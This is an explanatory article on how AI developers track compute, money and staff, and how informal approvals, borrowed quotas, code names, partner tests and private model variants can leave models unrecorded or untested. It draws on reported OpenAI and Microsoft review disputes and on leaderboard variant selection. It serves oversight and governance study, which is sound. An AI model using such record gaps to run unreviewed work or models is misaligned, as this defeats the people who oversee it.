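# Internal accountability and resource tracking at AI developers

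## Background: an AI developer's resources and the records kept of them

An AI developer is a company that trains its own large AI models, using computing power ("compute"), money and staff. How managers divide these resources among teams and projects determines which models the company builds, how thoroughly it tests them and who can use them. Internal accountability means that people in the company can trace any model back to whoever requested it and whoever approved it. Resource tracking is the bookkeeping that lets them do so. Every large firm does some of this, but it matters more at an AI developer because a small group with enough chips can produce a powerful model in weeks, and the model is a computer file that a colleague can copy unnoticed.

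### The three resources and the work they pay for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines compute broadly, as the chips, software and data centres that AI work needs. Inside a company, people mostly use the word for time on the chips and the work done in that time. A company spends money on compute, salaries and data, but it cannot get more compute quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest training jobs need months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. The stock of chips is therefore more or less fixed in any given week, so giving one team more leaves less for the others.

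In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off that divides compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. The three shares always add up to one. Gan quotes a filing in which the developer Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that managers can move it from one use to another. Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased or dedicated equipment may prove poorly suited to its needs, so the pool is not perfectly fungible. Real clusters also contain chips that are idle or awaiting repair, and a company's recorded shares of compute add up to one only if its records include a category for these chips.

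Staff are easier to count because personnel departments already have headcounts by role and salary. Chan and colleagues regard separating labour costs from compute costs as straightforward accounting. However, a headcount doesn't show how the people on a team spent their time.

Most of the compute goes to five kinds of work. Experiments are small and medium-sized jobs that test ideas before the company commits a large budget to them. Final training runs use the ideas that worked to produce a model the company intends to use. They begin with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data, and continue with post-training, which refines its abilities and behaviour. Evaluation is the systematic testing of what a model can do and what harm could follow. The last two kinds are internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use a model, and serving customers.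 Both consist mainly of inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it.

The boundaries between the five are not always clear. When a researcher has an AI agent run an experiment overnight, running the agent is internal deployment and the job it launches is an experiment, but both may use the same chips under the same user name. A successful experiment can also become a product without anyone deciding that it is no longer an experiment.

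### Units and terms

Internal budgets usually count chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not the chip does useful work in that time. Laws and research papers instead count FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of competition between states, writes the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

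A simple formula connects the two units. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets it out as part of a proposal for auditing cloud providers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches. If a chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and a job runs at 40 percent utilisation, one chip-hour comes to 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation, the company pays the same for the chip-hour but gets half as many operations. Calculating FLOP therefore requires a utilisation measurement from the machines as well as the bill for reserved chips.

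The conversion matters because some laws attach duties to a number of FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. On the chip just described, that is about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. The Act counts the cumulative total, so the useful definition of a training run is one continuous job, or a planned series of jobs, that produces or changes a model. Engineers often stop and restart long jobs, and a company that treated every restart as a new run might never find a run above the threshold.

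In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep a growing number of systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in service, and argue that internal deployment carries serious risks of its own. A company's own records can be the only evidence that an internal model exists, because the model may leave none of the outside traces of a public release, such as a price list, documentation and users.

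A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The rules typically take an if-then form: if a model has a certain capability, the company must take certain measures before going further. Several developers began to publish such documents in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing them. The people who apply a framework can only apply it to models they know about.

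### Payments, jobs and results

A company can know exactly how much it spent on compute without knowing what its staff built with it. This happens because finance staff record payments, the software that runs the cluster records jobs, and research teams record results, often in three unconnected systems.

Suppose a researcher uses 512 chips from Friday evening to Sunday evening, 24,576 chip-hours in all, to retrain an existing model to find security flaws in software. Some weeks later, the finance department receives an invoice for the whole cluster for the whole month. The amount is correct and includes the weekend's use, but the invoice does not list that use separately.

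The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Shared Cloud Costs*, a guide from an industry body for people who manage cloud spending, explains why an invoice may not show what each team used. A company can tag a cluster with an owner, but many teams' applications may run inside it, so accountants split the shared charge by a rule. In one of the guide's examples, three departments share a support charge of $12,000. Under an even split each pays $4,000, and in proportion to their other spending they pay $6,000, $3,600 and $2,400. Both methods cover the full charge, but neither involves measuring who used the service. Usage is often even harder to trace in bills for AI services because, as the FinOps Foundation notes elsewhere, many arrive without built-in tags and engineers have to add the tracking themselves.

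The cluster's own record is much more specific about the work. Slurm, a widely used program that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster, can store each job's name, its user, the machines it ran on, its start and end times and its exit status. For the weekend in question, the record would show a user name, a run time of 48 hours, a list of machines and a job name chosen by the researcher, which may not describe the work. The exit status shows whether the program ended without an error, but nothing about the model it left on a disk. Colleagues are also unlikely to come across the entry, because the command for looking up past jobs shows ordinary users only their own unless they ask for more, according to the manual from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm.

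If the job's purpose and outcome are recorded anywhere, they will be in the researcher's notes. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for scientists who use large computers, advises against keeping such notes by hand in spreadsheets or text files, because this makes it hard to tell which set-up produced which result. It recommends software that automatically records the settings, the versions of the data and code, the finished model and its scores. This is good practice and meets the researcher's needs, but it may not meet the company's, since even a complete entry can lack both the cost of the run and the name of anyone who approved it.

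Joining the three records is partly a clerical task. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026), which presents a tool for dividing up AI costs, describes the systems involved as "never designed to agree". The same team can appear as a cost centre in one, a team number in another and a tag on individual requests in the third, and someone has to establish that all three refer to the same team. Even then, errors occur where the records are joined. The paper examines labels that fail to carry over when one copy of a model runs across several parts of a cluster, costs that are counted twice, and incomplete billing data.

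Partial remedies take little work. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a research cluster where users can add a project label to the command that submits a job, and the system stores the label with the job. Its designers wanted to work out each project's energy use, but the label could also be used to track money or chip-hours. The weakness is that users decide whether to add a label and which one. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, goes further. It records the cost of each run alongside the work and reserves part of the project's budget for the estimated cost of remote computing before the computing starts. This is easier for one scientist paying one bill than for a company whose staff share thousands of chips.

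Records held by outsiders do not show which part of an AI developer used a resource. A cloud provider keeps allocation logs, bills and usage measurements, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors compare. But the provider files all of these under the customer, which in this case is the entire company.

Developers seldom lack the raw data. Chan and colleagues think leading developers probably track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan. The hard part, in their view, is sorting that compute by use. This is an outside estimate, but it fits what billing and cluster tools can and cannot record.

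### Four questions

For any model on its systems, a company with good records can answer four questions without having to ask around.

1. Who asked for it? The answer should be a named person and a purpose. A user name on a job is a start, but it may belong to an automated process or to someone who was running the job as a favour.
2. Who approved it? This means the person or body that agreed to the work and to the resources for it, with a date and any conditions.
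3. What did it use? Chips, hours, money and staff time belong here, and so do the data and any earlier model that it was built from.
4. What came out, and what tests did it go through? A usable answer identifies the exact version of the model, where its files are, who can run it, and the results of each test on that version.

For the weekend run, the cluster's log gives a hint about the first question. It answers part of the third by recording the chips and hours, but not the money, staff time, data or earlier model. The researcher's notes cover half of the fourth. None of the three systems answers the second, which is probably typical, because approvals tend to happen in meetings and messages. A written approval can also mean little. Chan and colleagues caution that formal permissions may differ from practice, either because managers grant exceptions freely or because the person approving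 barely looks. They are writing about lists of what AI systems may do without human review, but the same caution applies to permissions for people.

### Four failures

The procedures for recording, reviewing and auditing this work exist to catch four failures. None of them requires bad intent.

An unrecorded model is one that somebody can run but that is not on any list of the company's models. The weekend model may be one. By the formula above, and on the same assumptions about the chips, retraining it took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well under one percent of the EU threshold, so a search for large jobs would miss it. Yet it probably keeps most of what the original model could do and is better at finding security flaws.

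A skipped review occurs when work moves past a stage without the test or approval that the company's rules require there. An unrecorded model will usually have skipped its reviews too, since reviewers cannot examine a model they do not know about. But a team can also enter its model in every list and still start using it a week before the tests finish. To detect that, a checker needs the dates of approval and first use, which are normally stored in different systems.

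The third failure is a broken resource promise. Managers promise a team a certain amount of compute, or the company promises the public that a certain share will go to safety work, and the chips go elsewhere. Often nobody decides to break the promise. Urgent jobs take priority week after week, and by the end of the quarter the team has had half of what it expected. Gan observes that enforcing any division of compute requires seeing how people use it, and that telling safety research from capability research is harder than telling training from inference. A promise of chip-hours to a named team is therefore fairly easy to check, but checking a promised share for safety work depends on what the company counts as safety.

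Unauthorised use is any use of chips or a model, by a person or an AI agent, without permission or for a purpose the permission doesn't cover. It ranges from running a private side project on idle chips to staff running a model that the company had restricted to a small testing group. Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions. Without such rules, it is hard to say what counts as unauthorised. The cluster's log shows which account ran a job, but a checker must also find the approval to tell whether the job was allowed.

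## How compute, money and staff are divided among teams

Most approvals to use chips draw on a larger allocation. For example, a researcher might get 512 chips for a weekend from a manager, who allocates the team's share of the chips that someone more senior set aside for research. Each of these decisions could leave a record of who agreed to what, but whether it does depends a good deal on how the company divides its resources.

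### Who decides

According to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, the company's top executives decide how to split compute between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share, and a small team moves chips between projects.

A split between research and products shapes the company's budget, so the finance department has its own reasons to keep a written record of it. Moves between projects are smaller and probably far more frequent, and two people can agree in a short conversation to move a few hundred chips for a few days. An auditor at a company organised like this would want to see the small team's records first, because they come closest to showing which project had which chips on a given day.

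In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, held when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Brockman said that the company had been short of compute for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. The account is plausible, though a company spending heavily on data centres has an interest in stressing scarcity. If it is right, teams have strong reasons to watch their share closely. They also have reasons to keep chips they are not using and to describe their work in whatever way is most likely to get them more.

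Google and Meta must first divide their computing power between their AI labs and their other businesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing resources, estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit). The range is wide because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and Google's other AI applications. Epoch has the same difficulty with Meta.

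SpaceX has its own AI lab but also rents chips to a competitor. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. SpaceX's own researchers can't use chips promised to a customer, so a commercial contract can determine how part of a lab's compute is used before research managers make any decisions.

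Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, buy much of their compute from others. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines the documents that both companies published before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development compute, so an auditor should be able to calculate the total cost from its providers' invoices. Z.ai relies mainly on outside services but also owns and leases some equipment, so invoices alone would give an incomplete total. Its prospectus does not give the research cost of its own hardware separately.

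No developer can move all of its compute freely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to customers from their own data centres, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may not have enough control over those chips to switch them to research. Chip type is also a constraint. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini describes software that the company built over several years to assign work to particular chips and clouds. Managers at such a company decide how much compute a project gets, while software largely determines where it runs. One project can therefore appear on several suppliers' bills, and its total compute use can be worked out only from the developer's own records.

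### What the companies spend

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this spending went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the estimated share for serving customers at less than a third, or under $3 billion.

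Anthropic's quarterly compute bill tripled between the first and third quarters. Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion of the half-year total for the first. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the bill reached $9.9 billion in the third. Part of the rise came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. Two identical experiments can therefore cost quite different amounts depending on whose chips they run on, and a project's share of the money may not match its share of the chips.

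Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis notes that Brockman testified OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

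Growth like this quickly makes an allocation out of date. Spending that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Suppose a company promises its evaluation team 1,000 of its 10,000 chips in January. If the company has 20,000 chips by July and the team still has 1,000, the company has kept its promise, but the team's share has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent. A promise of compute should therefore state whether it is for a number of chips or a share of the total and, if it is a share, when the company will recalculate it.

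The most detailed split of OpenAI's spending covers 2024. Press reports that year put it at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $6.8 billion in total. Epoch combined training and research into $5 billion for research and development because it could not find out how OpenAI distinguishes the two. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year.

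Comparing these splits between companies is risky because the companies account for compute differently. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models in its own products, and it booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the compute in such arrangements and books all of the revenue. Serving customers through a partner therefore counts towards Anthropic's compute bill but not towards OpenAI's for 2024, which makes OpenAI's spending look more concentrated on research.

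Staff cost far less than compute. According to Dina, Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its compute bill. Epoch AI had earlier found, in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. A company that controls salaries and purchases closely but allocates compute by informal agreement has its strictest controls on the smaller part of its spending.

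### Four ways to allocate compute

Managers can give each team a fixed quota, decide requests one by one, let software rank the jobs in a queue, or charge teams for what they use. Most large organisations probably mix these methods, which affect speed, fairness and record-keeping differently.

| Method | Speed | Fairness | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota for each team | Quick within the quota, slow to change | Protects small teams, but also preserves old bargains | A dated list of promises, which may not match actual use |
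| Executive decision, case by case | Quick for requests that reach an executive | Favours people with access and a persuasive case | Often just a message, unless someone writes the decision up |
| Priority queue with interruptible jobs | Urgent work starts almost at once, other work may wait for days | Same rules for everyone, but work without a deadline loses | An automatic entry for each job, usually without a reason |
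| Internal charging | Quick for any team with money left | Favours teams with large budgets | An amount and a payer, but not necessarily a purpose |

The main drawback of a quota is that chips can sit idle. If the evaluation team above uses only 600 of its 1,000 chips for a week, 67,200 chip-hours go to waste. At $2 per chip-hour, a price within the range Denain and Wu assume, that is about $134,000. Other teams will notice and ask to borrow the chips, and refusing would be wasteful. But after a few loans, the list of quotas no longer shows who is using what. It still records what the company promised, and a checker can compare it with the cluster's log to see what each team received.

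Executives have to decide some cases themselves. A large training run can take chips away from many teams for months, and no formula can determine whether the run is worth that. Executive decisions work less well for small requests, which pile up, and for temporary ones, which tend to last. Suppose an executive takes 500 chips from the evaluation team to help with a product launch. The team loses 84,000 chip-hours a week until it gets the chips back, and if nobody set a return date, it has to ask for them as a favour. A written decision should therefore name the project that receives the chips, the team that gives them up, and the date that team gets them back.

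In a priority queue, scheduling software makes the routine choices. It ranks waiting jobs and stops less important jobs when an important one needs more chips than are free. The stopped jobs can resume later if they have been saving their progress regularly. A 512-chip job that saves every hour loses an average of half an hour of work when it stops, or 256 chip-hours, plus restart time. Some schedulers also lower a team's priority after it has used more than its share, so that one team doesn't crowd out the rest.

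Someone still has to decide which work is important. If researchers set their own priorities, they will soon mark most jobs urgent. If managers set them, they will tend to put product launches ahead of evaluations and long-term safety research, which seldom have a customer waiting. The log records how long each job waited, so a reader can at least see this happening. It is harder to work out from the log what an experiment cost, because a job that the scheduler interrupted six times ran in seven separate stretches that someone has to add up.

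With internal charging, each team receives a budget and pays for the chips it uses. This helps keep records accurate because people check their bills. A manager whose team is charged for another team's run will complain and get the record corrected. But a team has no reason to report a run it wasn't charged for, and nobody complains about costs that end up in a shared overhead account.

The company also has to choose what price to charge teams for compute. This is difficult for a company like Anthropic, which uses both cheaper long-term compute and more expensive short-term compute. If a company charges every team the average price, an extra experiment looks cheaper than it is, because the company may have to buy the additional chips at the higher short-term rate. If it charges the short-term rate, teams with no revenue may cut back on work that the company needs. For example, an evaluation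 team earns nothing when it finds a problem with a product, and may delay other teams' income. Such teams need a budget that managers can't quietly spend on something else.

A mixed arrangement is probably best for a company that wants both speed and a usable record. Teams whose work others might push aside get a quota, a queue allocates whatever is free, and executives handle exceptions. Comparing the quota with the queue's log then shows whether a team received what it was promised. This depends on people recording each exception as a transfer with a name and a date, because otherwise the log will show a shortfall that nobody can explain.

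### Assigning people

Chips are of little use to a team that has no time to use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as inputs that limit each other: researchers without compute can't test their ideas, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. One version of the model, which Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

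software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling only the labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling only the compute multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both multiplies it by 2. The exponents are assumptions about a whole company and would differ from team to team. Still, the model helps explain why managers who move chips to an urgent project usually want to move people too, and why a record of only one is incomplete.

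The simplest case is a formal team with a leader, a budget and a standing purpose, such as Anthropic's Science of Scaling team under Ted Moskovitz. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team studies how compute turns into better models, to reduce the company's uncertainty before it commits the compute. If a job in the log belongs to such a team, a checker has a fair idea of its purpose and knows whom to ask.

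Managers set up a temporary task force when a problem cuts across teams, such as a weakness that several groups must fix before a launch. This is quick because nobody has to hire or reorganise. But the members usually still belong officially to their home teams and may go on using those teams' chips. If twelve people from four teams each run their part of the work on their own team's quota, the task force's compute use is split across four accounts, and none of them shows the total. When the task force breaks up, its members return to their old work, and the model they built may have no owner.

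Lending individual staff is even quicker and leaves even fewer records. Suppose an evaluation team of ten lends four engineers to a product team for six weeks. The personnel department still counts ten evaluators, so the company's testing capacity appears unchanged. Slurm, the scheduling program, charges a job to the user's default account unless the user names another, so the engineers' product work may also be recorded as evaluation compute. And if the product team gives them access to an unreleased model, they may still have that access after they return. A one-line entry for each engineer would prevent most of this confusion if it gave the engineer's name, both teams, the project, the account to charge and the dates on which the loan and the access end.

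Weeks of each person's time are a better measure of the staff a project used than personnel costs are. Dina reported that Anthropic's personnel costs fell from $1.857 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.711 billion in the third because some employees' share options had fully vested. Pay in shares made up $1.1 billion of the third-quarter figure. A project that used the same people for the same hours in both quarters could therefore appear cheaper in the third.

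AI agents also make it harder to count a project's workforce. Anthropic estimated that research and development done by AI used about 12 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, twice the share used for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A manager who wants more agents on a project needs only more compute, not a transfer from another team or approval to hire. The added agents therefore appear only in the compute records.

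### Why experiments are harder to follow than one large run

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figure was 22.6 percent at MiniMax for the year to September 2025 and 12.3 percent at Z.ai for the year to June 2025. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (text and other material that a model generates for use in training), and unreleased models.

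The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The figures also measure money rather than operations, and utilisation tends to be lower in experiments. If final runs reached 40 percent utilisation and everything else reached 20 percent, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18 percent of the operations, which is nearly double their share of the spending but still a small minority.

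A final training run is hard to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. The low ends of these ranges give 86.4 million chip-hours, and many people in the company must have known about a project that large. The same amount of compute is enough for 18,750 experiments that each use 64 chips for three days. A reviewer can read the plan for one large run in an afternoon but could not read 18,750 plans, and many small experiments never have a plan.

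Experiments also have less definite results. Some end in a finding and a model that the researcher deletes, or means to delete. Others produce synthetic data that is used to train a later model, so the earlier model influences the later one. One experiment may inform several products, so there is no single right project to charge. OpenAI's accountants faced a similar problem when they spread the cost of research compute over several years. Recording experiments by the question they are meant to answer, with one entry for, say, twenty runs that test the same idea, is easier than deciding in advance which product each run belongs to.

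Waste is also harder to see in experiments than in final runs. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging, while the engineers on a final run try to keep the chips busy throughout. If 10,000 chips stop working during a final run, someone will ask why within minutes, but a researcher's 64 reserved chips can sit idle all weekend without anyone mentioning it. Because low use is normal in an experimental cluster, unrecorded work there can go unnoticed.

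Experiments use more compute over time, so a size limit that separates them from major models soon becomes outdated. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. At that rate, the same kind of experiment would need eight times as much compute after three years. A company that exempts small runs from registration must therefore choose between a fixed limit, which will cover more and more routine experiments, and a rising one, which will eventually exempt models that would once have counted as major.

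The boundaries of large training runs may be becoming less clear. The Information reported that Peter Hoeschele, who runs the team behind OpenAI's Stargate data centres, said at an event that the company's models are now in more or less constant training. In the past, OpenAI stopped training a model when it reached a certain point. Hoeschele called constant training the ideal, so OpenAI may not fully work this way yet. A developer that does has to decide for itself when one model ends and the next begins, because the run no longer has an end date.

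## How informal arrangements hide what is built and tested

People at an AI developer can usually agree on a piece of work faster than they can record it. Most of these informal arrangements are harmless, and some good research starts this way. But each kind leaves a gap in a particular record, and someone checking later may need that record to find out that a model exists or that nobody tested it.

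### Spoken approval

When a manager approves something only aloud, there is no record of who agreed, to what, when, or on what conditions. Even if the cluster's log records the job in full detail and everyone involved is honest, it can be impossible a year later to establish whether the manager agreed to an experiment or to a launch. The problem gets worse when a second person passes the approval on, because everyone else then relies on that person's account.

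A dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft said that the companies had defined capability thresholds, and that a model crossing one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Later that year OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a screenshot reportedly from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In it, chief executive Sam Altman indicated that the legal team did not think the model needed the joint board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this.

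The question came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Dupré does not name the model, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Murati also described a pattern of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

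Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo asked an expert witness to assume this, so it is not a finding. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle whether the lawyers' claims about the model were true.

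The testimony supports a narrower claim than Molo's. Two senior executives disagreed about whether the lawyers had granted an exemption, and neither seems to have had a written exemption to cite. It is uncertain whether the model missed its review. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thinks the decision not to use the joint board was "not crazy" and objects instead to misreporting the lawyers' opinion. The screenshot became part of a file of complaints that preceded Altman's brief removal in November 2023.

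OpenAI's directors had a similar problem a year earlier. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to Silicon UK, Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", making it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working. Toner voted to remove Altman, so she is not a neutral witness. Still, any director with access to a dated list of the safety board's approvals could have checked Altman's claim in minutes.

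### Borrowed chips and side projects

When a team runs a job on another team's quota, the log includes the job but attributes it to the team that owns the quota. If an evaluation team lends idle chips to a product team and nobody records the loan, the product appears to have used less compute than it did, and the company appears to have used more for testing. Overstating testing matters if the company has made a public promise about safety work, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured.

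Borrowing can also take a project past a limit without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might require a review for any run above 100,000 chip-hours. If a team uses 60,000 chip-hours from its own quota and borrows another 60,000 from a second team, the run is over the limit, but each account shows only 60,000. This can happen by accident, when a team borrows chips simply because its own quota ran out.

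A side project is work that a researcher pursues alongside an assigned job. The log usually lists it under the right user but doesn't record its purpose, as with the weekend run on 512 chips, and often nobody else hears about the result. Most side projects fail, and little is lost beyond the chip time if they are forgotten. But if one succeeds, a dozen people may depend on the model within a few months even though nobody has assessed it, because the researcher never had a clear occasion to ask for a review.

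### Code-named work

Companies legitimately use code names to hide products and research from competitors. The team working on a code-named project may keep excellent records, but other staff don't know what the name refers to. A reviewer who finds "Heron" in the cluster's log can't tell whether it is a speech model or a system for finding software flaws, and may not have permission to ask.

Restricting a project to a few people also reduces the number who could notice a missed test. If the company draws up the list of insiders with only leaks in mind, it may leave out the safety staff, who are neither building nor selling the model. A model may also have one code name in training, another in evaluation and a third on a partner's servers, so a worrying result under one name doesn't reach people who know the model by another. Someone responsible for reviewing models needs access to the full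 list of names, even if hardly anyone else has it.

### Tests through a partner

When a partner company tests a developer's model, it uses its own machines and its own users. The developer's records may show that it handed the model over, but not who tried it or what went wrong. Each company can also assume that the other obtained approval for the test.

Something like this reportedly happened with GPT-4. In late 2022, months before OpenAI released the model, Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India. The chatbot called itself Sydney, and it became notorious in February 2023 after telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered Sydney earlier, and that one had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not initially disclose the Indian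 test. In 2023, the company said the test had used earlier models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald republished. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested the new model without the joint safety board's approval. The board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this and said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In April 2026, however, a New Yorker investigation reported that the tests had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

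If these reports are right, the test went ahead without the joint board's approval. Reporting in the New Yorker and the Wall Street Journal matches Kokotajlo's account on this point, so the evidence is fairly good despite Microsoft's denial. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's directors found out by chance, when an employee told one of the independent directors about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

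Responsibility is harder to assign because accounts differ. In thezvi's reading of the Journal's report, Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead with the test, while in Madhyamam's account OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft proceeded anyway. If OpenAI had given Microsoft written permission with the model, stating what Microsoft could do with it and who had agreed, it would be easy to tell which account is right.

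The people involved may also have been honestly confused. In 2023, Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021, but Shaw said in 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. People at the two companies may have disagreed about which body had authority in 2022, or about whether a limited test counted as a first release. Shaw's denial, if wrong, could still have been sincere, because the records the press office consulted may not have listed the test. These possibilities make the episode weaker evidence of a plan to deceive than it first appears, though they would not excuse exposing users to a model that the responsible reviewers had not cleared.

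The case had little effect at the time. Microsoft later released the chatbot widely, and the directors added the episode to their grievances against Altman.

### Private variants

Developers routinely train several versions of a model, test them all and release the best. They tend to lose the records of the versions they don't release, including what those versions were, how they scored and whether anyone can still run them.

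*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could enter many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking that developers like to advertise. Singh and colleagues collected a large number of these match-ups, asked each model which company had made it, and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025.

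Picking the best of 27 scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores will, on average, be about 20 points (two standard deviations) above the true value, so the ranking would mislead even if every published score were genuine.

Meta does not appear to have skipped any approval here, since the site allowed private testing. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that they had described the practice publicly since March 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. Many of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, a competing developer, so they also had an interest in the outcome. Their point about selection still holds because it follows from the arithmetic, but the size of the effect in practice is open to dispute.

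The site's operators had already tightened their rules shortly before the paper appeared, after Meta took second place with a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

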